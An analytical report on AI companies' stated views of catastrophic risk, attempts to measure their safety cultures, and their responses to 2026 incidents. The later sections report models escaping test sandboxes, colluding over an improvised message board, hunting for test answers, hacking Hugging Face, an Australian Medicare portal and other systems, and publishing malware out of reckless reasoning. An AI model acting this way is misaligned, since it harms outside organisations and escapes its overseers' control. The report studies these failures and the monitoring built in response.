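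Politics and money together best explain Altman's optimism in 2025. The renewed alarm in 2026 was probably a response mainly to the models' behavior, since Anthropic and OpenAI began calling for a slowdown soon after disclosing it and before the election campaign peaked. Politics then made it safer for the other leaders to agree in public.

### Anthropic delays a training run

In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that their declarations were a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". Amodei gave a partial answer in his November essay, saying that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Pretraining is the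 long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged the delay by how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate as two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. The group's members think this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and better methods can make up much of the lost time once the training run starts.

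Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland's group thinks this would matter more. If developers kept it up while AI was rapidly improving itself, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs. The group also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it was always unlikely to think much of six weeks.

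Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much the delay interrupted Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a public deception. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint about earlier temporary slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

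Zuckerberg's account of the Muse delay shows that delays are a poor measure of how much a company fears catastrophe. He says Meta held back a product for several months, longer than Anthropic's six-week delay, although he is much less worried about AI than Amodei. Holding back a finished product is different from postponing the training of a more powerful model, and a company may hold a product back to avoid ordinary security bugs.

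### How much do the statements reveal about belief?

A statement is evidence of belief only if people who hold the belief are more likely to make it than people who do not. In terms of odds:

odds of belief after the statement = odds before × (chance that a believer says it ÷ chance that a non-believer says it)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that an executive fears a catastrophe. If 90% of executives who fear one would call for a joint slowdown, and 60% of the others would too, then such a call raises the probability that this executive fears a catastrophe to 60%. If 30% of those who fear a catastrophe would halt their company's work even if no other company did, but only 3% of the others would, then a halt raises the probability from 50% to about 91%.

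Most of what the leaders said in 2026 is like the call for a joint slowdown. A company can easily promise to slow down if the others do, because it doesn't have to act until they accept. By VandeHei and Allen's count, eleven weeks after the first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement, although the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Anthropic's six-week training delay is stronger evidence because the company acted alone, but it is much weaker than a halt would be, since the delay may have reduced Anthropic's lead very little.

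Musk, Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg had far less commercial reason to take a position on AI risk in the mid-2010s, so their statements from then are better evidence of what they believe. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. Altman said in 2015, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he founded a company. That same year, an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". All but Altman have been fairly consistent since. Musk, Amodei and probably Altman believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Zuckerberg's doubts are probably genuine.

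Public statements are poor evidence of how strongly someone holds a belief or when it changed. Altman has supported licensing, opposed it, and then supported something like it again, and he could have taken all three positions without changing his mind about the danger.

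## Can the safety cultures of AI companies be measured and compared?

Executives' statements about risk are a weak guide to what their staff do when a safety check threatens a deadline. Researchers who study dangerous industries look instead at safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how an organisation handles danger when nobody is checking. If outsiders could measure safety culture, they could find out whether companies that disagree about catastrophic risk also behave differently, and which would be likely to keep to a common standard after signing it.

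### From Chernobyl to staff surveys

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine that April. In 1991 the group defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, of both organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority and give each issue the attention it deserves. The group later revised its account of Chernobyl, putting more blame on the reactor's design and extending its criticism from the plant's operators to the designers and regulators.

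*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) attributes the Chernobyl disaster partly to haste. Soviet leaders wanted reactors built quickly, and the industry ignored hazards and design flaws to keep up. On the night of the accident, the plant delayed a safety test for hours because factories needed power to meet their quarterly quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the danger this created. The operators later insisted that they had followed procedure, so an inspector looking only for broken rules could have missed the problem.

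Nuclear operators and airlines combine several methods to assess safety culture, because attitudes can't be observed directly. Nuclear plants survey their staff anonymously, asking, for example, whether they would report their own mistakes, and visiting reviewers interview workers and watch them work. Airlines audit procedures, count the safety reports that crews file, and sometimes put a trained observer in the cockpit of an ordinary flight.

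Each method can mislead when used alone. Staff may give the answers their managers want, and a plant can tidy up before an audit. Reporting rates are especially hard to interpret, because they depend on two things at once:

reports = safety problems × share of problems that staff report

Suppose one airline has 100 problems a year and its crews report 60 of them, while another has 200 and its crews report 40. The second airline has fewer reports, but twice as many problems and a much less open culture. Interviews and observation help to show whether a low number of reports reflects few problems or a reluctance to report them.

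### The AI Safety Index

AI companies have no equivalent of these combined assessments. The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute collected public documents, news reports and companies' answers to a questionnaire up to 3 June. Seven reviewers then graded the evidence: five AI professors, the director of an Oxford governance institute and the founder of a youth advocacy group. Each company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

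| Company | Overall score | Grade | Existential safety | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Answered the questionnaire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | 0.0 | Yes, except on whistleblowing |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | 0.5 | No |
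| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.5 | No |

The failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe, so the index does not support a simple ranking by region.

Very little of it concerns culture. The closest indicator covers how companies have treated employees who raised concerns, and the institute admits that relying on documented practices may lead it to undervalue safety culture. The institute proposes a good benchmark, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but cites no such survey for any of the nine companies.

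### Why did NVIDIA come top for risk culture?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to score culture more directly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published after an AI summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, 8%.

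Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA, the chip maker, scored highest at 75%, although its overall score was only 16%. NVIDIA promised to make risk awareness part of engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early warning signs, and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI came next with 50% each. Anthropic received credit for compulsory training in information security, and xAI for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

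NVIDIA's score is evidence of what the company wrote, but not much evidence of what its leaders believe, since Jensen Huang, the chief executive, dismisses the danger of catastrophe. His view is compatible with the practices NVIDIA describes, because drills and interviews with engineers also help to prevent ordinary failures. NVIDIA may have adopted them from its business selling computers for cars, where they are routine. A company could therefore have good safety habits without fearing extinction, which would be encouraging for a common standard.

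The score is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues did not check whether any drills took place, and they warn that companies may not keep their promises. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its safety tests, despite a commitment to share the results. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies behind the frontier can publish ambitious commitments more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. Even if NVIDIA does hold drills, they may prepare staff for the wrong hazard, as BP's work on preventing injuries did.

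Google DeepMind shows the opposite mismatch. Its framework scored 10% for its leaders' expressed commitment to safety, while Amazon's and xAI's each scored 50%. Stelling and colleagues counted only what was in the framework, and Demis Hassabis gives his warnings elsewhere.

### Whistleblowing on paper and in practice

Whistleblowing offers a better chance to compare promises with conduct, because some disputes become public. The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy on 29 criteria, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether the company forbids retaliation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI came within 0.3 points of one another, but their policies have different strengths. Unlike OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's lets investigators exchange messages with someone who reports anonymously. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within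 three months, while Anthropic sets no deadlines for either. None of the nine companies earned any points for measuring whether its system works.

The institute gave zero wherever it found no information, so a low score may reflect either a poor policy or an unpublished one. Scores also depend on which documents are assessed. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's framework 75% for protecting people who speak up and OpenAI's 25%, while the institute gave OpenAI 5.4 and xAI 1.0. Much of OpenAI's protection is in a separate policy on raising concerns, which Stelling and colleagues did not assess.

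Good policies have not prevented disputes. Meta obtained an arbitration order that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind claims that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google denies the claim. In January 2026 OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, citing sexual discrimination as the reason. The institute found no reported retaliation at Anthropic, which had publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

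These cases are too few and too varied for a ranking of the companies. Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so it would probably have more disputes even if both companies treated their staff equally well. Some cases in the index have nothing to do with AI safety, including a complaint about a sales manager's conduct that a British tribunal dismissed.

The institute also found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about how to grade this. Employees there may have had nothing to complain about, or may have been afraid to complain. China has no legal framework to protect people who raise concerns about AI safety, which makes the absence of complaints at its companies even harder to interpret.

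Public dissent is just as ambiguous. Two Anthropic employees openly supported Jacob Coxon's criticism of the company in September 2026. Their support could mean the company's internal channels had failed, but people who criticise their employer under their own names probably do not expect to lose their jobs.

### Outsiders with inside access

A few outsiders have seen material that companies do not publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its current models was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently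 ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last finding is a problem for every ranking that relies on public documents. Anthropic came first in both the index and the framework study, but on this point it looked worse to people who had read the internal version. Other companies might look even worse, or better, to people who had read their internal documents.

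The review was based only on the internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, published in November, of the risk that AI systems speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

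In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticisms suggest that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but readers cannot tell from them what METR may have overlooked or softened.

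Reviews of a single company also cannot show how it compares with its rivals. The closest thing to a common inspection is a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside those companies. It did not cover xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, and it focused more on the agents and their safeguards than on staff attitudes.

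A company that cooperates with such reviews risks looking worse than one that stays silent. Anthropic's August report disclosed several lapses, which Mowshowitz goes through one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For instance, the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring. Disclosing these lapses counts in favour of Anthropic's safety culture, even though the lapses themselves count against it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz later described that culture as "relatively strong" but still inadequate. That impression is reasonable, but another careful reader could weigh the same facts differently.

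### How much can the scores be trusted?

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire took the top five places in its index. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score, because it fills gaps in the evidence and is itself one of the 37 indicators. The institute cannot check most of the answers and assumes that companies' official reports are truthful.

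Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the boundary, and part of the index's text still gives it a C+. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh looks more serious. Reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, as well as gaps in xAI's testing. However, xAI also failed to return the questionnaire, for the first time since the first edition, and the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on military work and safety incidents. The reviewers choose their own weights within each domain and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the fall came from xAI's conduct.

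The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks, so agreement between the two rankings is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. SaferAI also had a stake in one result of its own study, because it had helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third.

A deeper problem is that the index's grades depend on a particular view of the hazard. One of its six domains, "existential safety", grades companies on their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A company that considers such AI a fantasy will have no plan and will fail this domain. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers, including Stuart Russell, share significant concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies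 that, like it, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because their customers add their own safety controls.

By a rough calculation, Mistral would still come last without the existential safety domain, and the top four companies would stay in the same order. The index counts all six domains equally, and an F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Across the other five domains, Mistral's average would be at most 0.40, and DeepSeek's, the next lowest, would be at least 0.42. Mistral also failed the domain on current harms, which relies heavily on standard safety tests of its models, so its scepticism does not fully explain its low rank.

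Removing one domain still leaves some of the bias. Other parts of the index credit companies whose leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks or endorse the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The framework study has a similar problem. Cohere argued in its framework that research on AI systems that copy themselves was too immature to justify tracking that risk. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere no more than 10% for explaining what it had excluded. They may have had good reason to find the explanation thin, but a low score of this kind could reflect a company's carelessness, its disagreement about the danger, or both.

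### Can a company install a safety culture?

Kroll and colleagues doubt that a culture can be measured by adding up policies and job titles. They repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers treat culture as something an organisation can install, like an operating system. In their view, a culture affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate. An airline's culture may let a junior pilot overrule a senior one, for example, but the intervention succeeds only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. They also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect on a group because the other members knew the dissent was insincere.

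They reject talk of existential risk from AI because they think it distracts from the ways real organisations fail. An index they designed would probably drop existential safety and give more weight to deadlines, maintenance and how companies treat internal critics. Their argument about culture would still apply to a company that feared human extinction, since fear alone does not give an engineer the power to stop a launch.

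Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* how a company could satisfy every formal requirement and still become more dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept of normalisation of deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but the damage seemed more acceptable each time the shuttle returned safely. The night before the last launch, some engineers feared that cold weather would make the seals fail. They had to prove that the flight was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

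Barkett and colleagues find four causes of this drift in the history of accidents:

- Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Past success makes the next risk look smaller than it is.
- Divisions between departments keep warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee, as when Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for its 737 MAX airliner.

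They argue that all four are present at frontier AI companies, which write and enforce most of their own safety policies and treat each release without a disaster as evidence that the next will be safe.

If Barkett and colleagues are right, risky conduct need not come from disbelief or greed. NASA's managers sincerely thought the launch was safe, partly because of the schedule they were working to. The safety practices of two AI companies could therefore drift apart without either company noticing, even if their leaders hold the same view of catastrophe. But Barkett and colleagues chose famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure.

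### What would a sound comparison need?

The most useful single step would be for an outsider to survey random samples of staff anonymously, which could measure both safety culture and beliefs. The survey would need about 300 responses from each company to distinguish reliably between one where 70% of staff feel able to raise concerns and one where 80% do. This is practical for the larger developers, which employ thousands of people, but a company would have to agree to it or a government would have to require it. Employees in countries with weak legal protection might also answer less frankly.

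The questions for staff should mostly be about conduct, such as whether they know who has the power to stop a training run, whether anyone has ever used it, and what happened to the last colleague who objected to a release. Researchers could ask separately how likely staff think a catastrophe is. They could then test whether people who fear catastrophe work more carefully, instead of building that assumption into the score.

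Counts of internal safety reports would help compare companies' safety cultures if outsiders also knew how many problems staff had failed to report. An evaluator could estimate this by planting harmless faults, such as a test result that should trigger a review, and recording how many of them staff reported.

Evaluators would also need the same access at each company and the right to publish without its permission. Barkett and colleagues recommend following the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the airlines and their regulator and publishes its findings in full. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that access alone would not be enough, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape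 human control. Without such a measure, an evaluator can find out whether managers ignored a warning about this risk, but not whether the warning was correct.

Finally, someone would have to check whether companies with better scores go on to have fewer or less serious accidents. There are only about nine companies to compare, and they largely decide which of their accidents the public hears about, so a convincing answer could take years.

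## How did the companies respond when their models broke into real systems?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had to explain similar accidents in which their models had broken into outsiders' computer systems. The companies' responses are better evidence of their safety culture than their published policies are, because being open about a break-in was embarrassing and fixing its causes took staff away from other work.

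Most of the break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests. To learn how dangerous a model would be in a hacker's hands, a developer asks it to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. The developer usually switches off some safeguards to see the most the model can do. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach any real company.

Anthropic, Google and Meta had all used tests from the same outside firm, Irregular, and a mistake had left those tests connected to the internet. OpenAI's case was more serious. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models got out of a test environment without any such mistake. The models then worked together without OpenAI's authorisation and spent days inside the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, looking for answers to the test.

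### Who learned of the break-ins, and when

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later. On 21 July, a day after making the connection, OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that the agent was its own. Sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI noticed nothing until after the threat was contained and somebody had alerted the FBI.

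OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, revealed earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating, and the cybersecurity tests resumed a few days before the attack.

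OpenAI was much slower to tell the Australian government about another breach. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company did not report the breach until 10 September, 83 days after it happened, and did so by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at the responsible agency first saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days.

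Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after telling Sam Altman by phone that the delay and the manner of the notification were unacceptable. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the date in the tabled documents. The government said the agent had seen no personal information. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

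In another case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. Later that month, OpenAI announced a new system for tracking and disclosing such behaviour. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

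After reading OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its test runs for incidents on 23 July and had found three by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents.

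The search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Although Anthropic was trying to be open, it overlooked this break-in for about seven months, finding it in August while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, found no others as serious, and disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September.

Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, when The Information reported it as an exclusive in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google confirmed its three incidents, all from May, on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google had notified the affected companies but, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), felt that the incidents did not require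 public disclosure.

### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

Meta blamed the tester, stating that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague". Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would issue a full retrospective, but TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), which reviewed the incidents on 20 September, still gave no explanation for Meta's incident other than the misconfiguration.

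Google said its model was trying to complete its task and stopped once it realised the targets were real. A spokesperson for Irregular, the tester, attributed the incidents to the same flaws that had affected other developers' tests. However, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so the mistake may not have been Irregular's alone.

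Anthropic's first explanation was similar to Meta's. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because it had told the models they had no internet access. It thought the models had reasonably mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped when it identified its target as real.

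Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew most of this. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it concluded that its models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their written reasoning.

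The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 real systems then installed. Researchers restarted the model from points partway through the episode and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. If the behaviour had been an honest mistake, these edits should have stopped it. Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and gave up only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers restarted the newer model that had stopped in the same way, it continued the attack more often than not, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

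Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two later models. The company cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

In July, OpenAI called its agents "hyperfocused" on the test, but by August it described them as misaligned. It found that they had learned to cheat, kept going on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI also blamed itself for not running its usual monitoring on the test. It estimated that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

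### What the companies changed, and what they stopped

OpenAI shut down the research model mainly responsible and restricted access to it. It extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and testing where its stronger models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also suspended some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the suspension included the company's largest planned run.

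These measures did not prevent another lapse. From 20 September to 1 October OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the current rules. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff must also argue from evidence that a model is safe, and the model must undergo a review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release.

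Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its search. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and that some were still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic installed a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test before they take effect, and asked outside testers to check that each environment is sealed and each task solvable. It agreed to let METR interview employees and to let those employees share confidential information.

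Anthropic made some major changes before anyone knew about the break-ins. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, after finding that many of the tasks rewarded cheating, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Bad publicity over the break-ins cannot explain these decisions, but Anthropic described the decisions only after the break-ins were known, when it had an interest in looking careful.

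Google said that its testing partner had changed its procedures. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have announced a pause.

| Company | Public disclosure | Explanation | Work paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face: two days after its own alert. Medicare: by the Australian government, 14 days after OpenAI's email | Misaligned agents and missing safeguards | Some reinforcement learning from the summer; training and testing of top models, 20 September to 1 October |
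| Anthropic | Three incidents: a week after it started looking. Fourth: in September | Operational failure at first, then misalignment | Cybersecurity tests; riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks |
| Google | About seven weeks after Irregular's notice, following a press report | A model doing its task in a faulty test | None announced |
| Meta | Within about two weeks of Irregular's notice, amid a press report | The tester's misconfiguration | None announced |

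### Do the responses follow from what the companies believe?

Anthropic, Meta and Google are the fairest companies to compare, because the same tester's mistake affected all three and they knew about it by the end of July. Meta confirmed its incident more than six weeks before Google confirmed its own incidents. If fear of catastrophe made companies more open, Google should have disclosed before Meta, since Demis Hassabis fears loss of control while Mark Zuckerberg worries more about who will own AI. The order probably depended on when reporters got each story. Of the three, only Anthropic seems to have published without pressure from reporters.

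The companies' beliefs about catastrophic risk match their explanations of the incidents better than the timing of their responses. The two companies whose leaders talk most about losing control of AI ended up diagnosing misalignment, while Meta and Google pointed to a faulty test. But Anthropic also pointed to a faulty test at first, and changed its mind after weeks of experiments. A company that takes misalignment seriously is more likely to pay for such experiments, so its beliefs may affect what it finds out as well as what it says. Meta and Google might have reached the same diagnosis if they had studied their models as closely and published the results.

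Each explanation also suited the company that gave it. Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a joint slowdown, and both cited their incidents as evidence that safety work must keep ahead of capabilities. Zuckerberg argues that each company can manage safety by itself, which fits better with an explanation that required only a more careful tester. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) did not accept that explanation. It called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on testing and disclosure.

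OpenAI's responses are the hardest to attribute to belief, because the same leaders handled three cases differently. They published a long report on the Hugging Face attack, kept quiet about the wiki and emailed the Medicare news to a public inbox. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes people in the field pressing OpenAI for a fuller account within days. Nobody outside the company was asking about Medicare. OpenAI's email to Australia also reads like an ordinary report of a software flaw. Its staff may have followed a routine designed for such flaws, without considering whether a government would want to know that an AI agent had found this one by breaking in.

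The companies' pauses differed partly because the incidents differed in severity. OpenAI's agents worked together for days and gained control of part of the company's research network, so even a company with no fear of extinction would have had to stop and make repairs. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single model, and Google's model stopped by itself. OpenAI's pause on 20 September is more suggestive of concern about catastrophic risk, because limited internet access sounds much less serious than the July attack. But Altman had endorsed a slowdown eight days earlier, and Australian officials already knew about the Medicare incident, so OpenAI had other reasons to look cautious.

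Lawyers may also have influenced what the companies disclosed. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and that risk could lead a company either to confess early or to say as little as possible. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to reveal problems before investors discovered them. Google may have followed the common computer security practice of telling the victim and fixing the fault without issuing a press release.

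### Developers that have disclosed nothing

TechSpot's September list of break-ins includes only OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers don't appear to have announced a similar incident since. Their models may never have broken into anything, perhaps because they are less capable or because their tests were properly sealed off from real systems. A developer that runs few dangerous tests would also have few accidents of this kind, but it would know less about what its models can do.

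The developers may also not have looked for break-ins. Anthropic knew of none until it searched its records, and the victims it reached had not noticed any. Or the developers may have found break-ins and not disclosed them. Until 18 September, Google's silence looked the same as that of a company with nothing to report.

Outside testers can sometimes report incidents themselves. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during its tests. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that some of the activity was sustained and aimed at real people. The public learned of these incidents without either company having to decide whether to report them, but only because both had given the institute their models to test.

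## Does safety come from spreading powerful AI or from containing it?

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was able to shut down the research model mainly responsible because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Nobody can shut down an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Some AI companies therefore think a powerful model should stay with its developer unless tests show it is safe to release. Others see more danger in a few companies or governments keeping the most powerful models to themselves.

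### Kimi K3 and the letters of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, and promised to publish its weights. Within days, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 22 July 2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks and other critics suspected regulatory capture.

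Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and NVIDIA, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model on releasing it and can hardly trace modified versions. But they opposed a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can study and run themselves. They added that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if a country relies on only a few of them, a single failure would hurt everyone. They wanted protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

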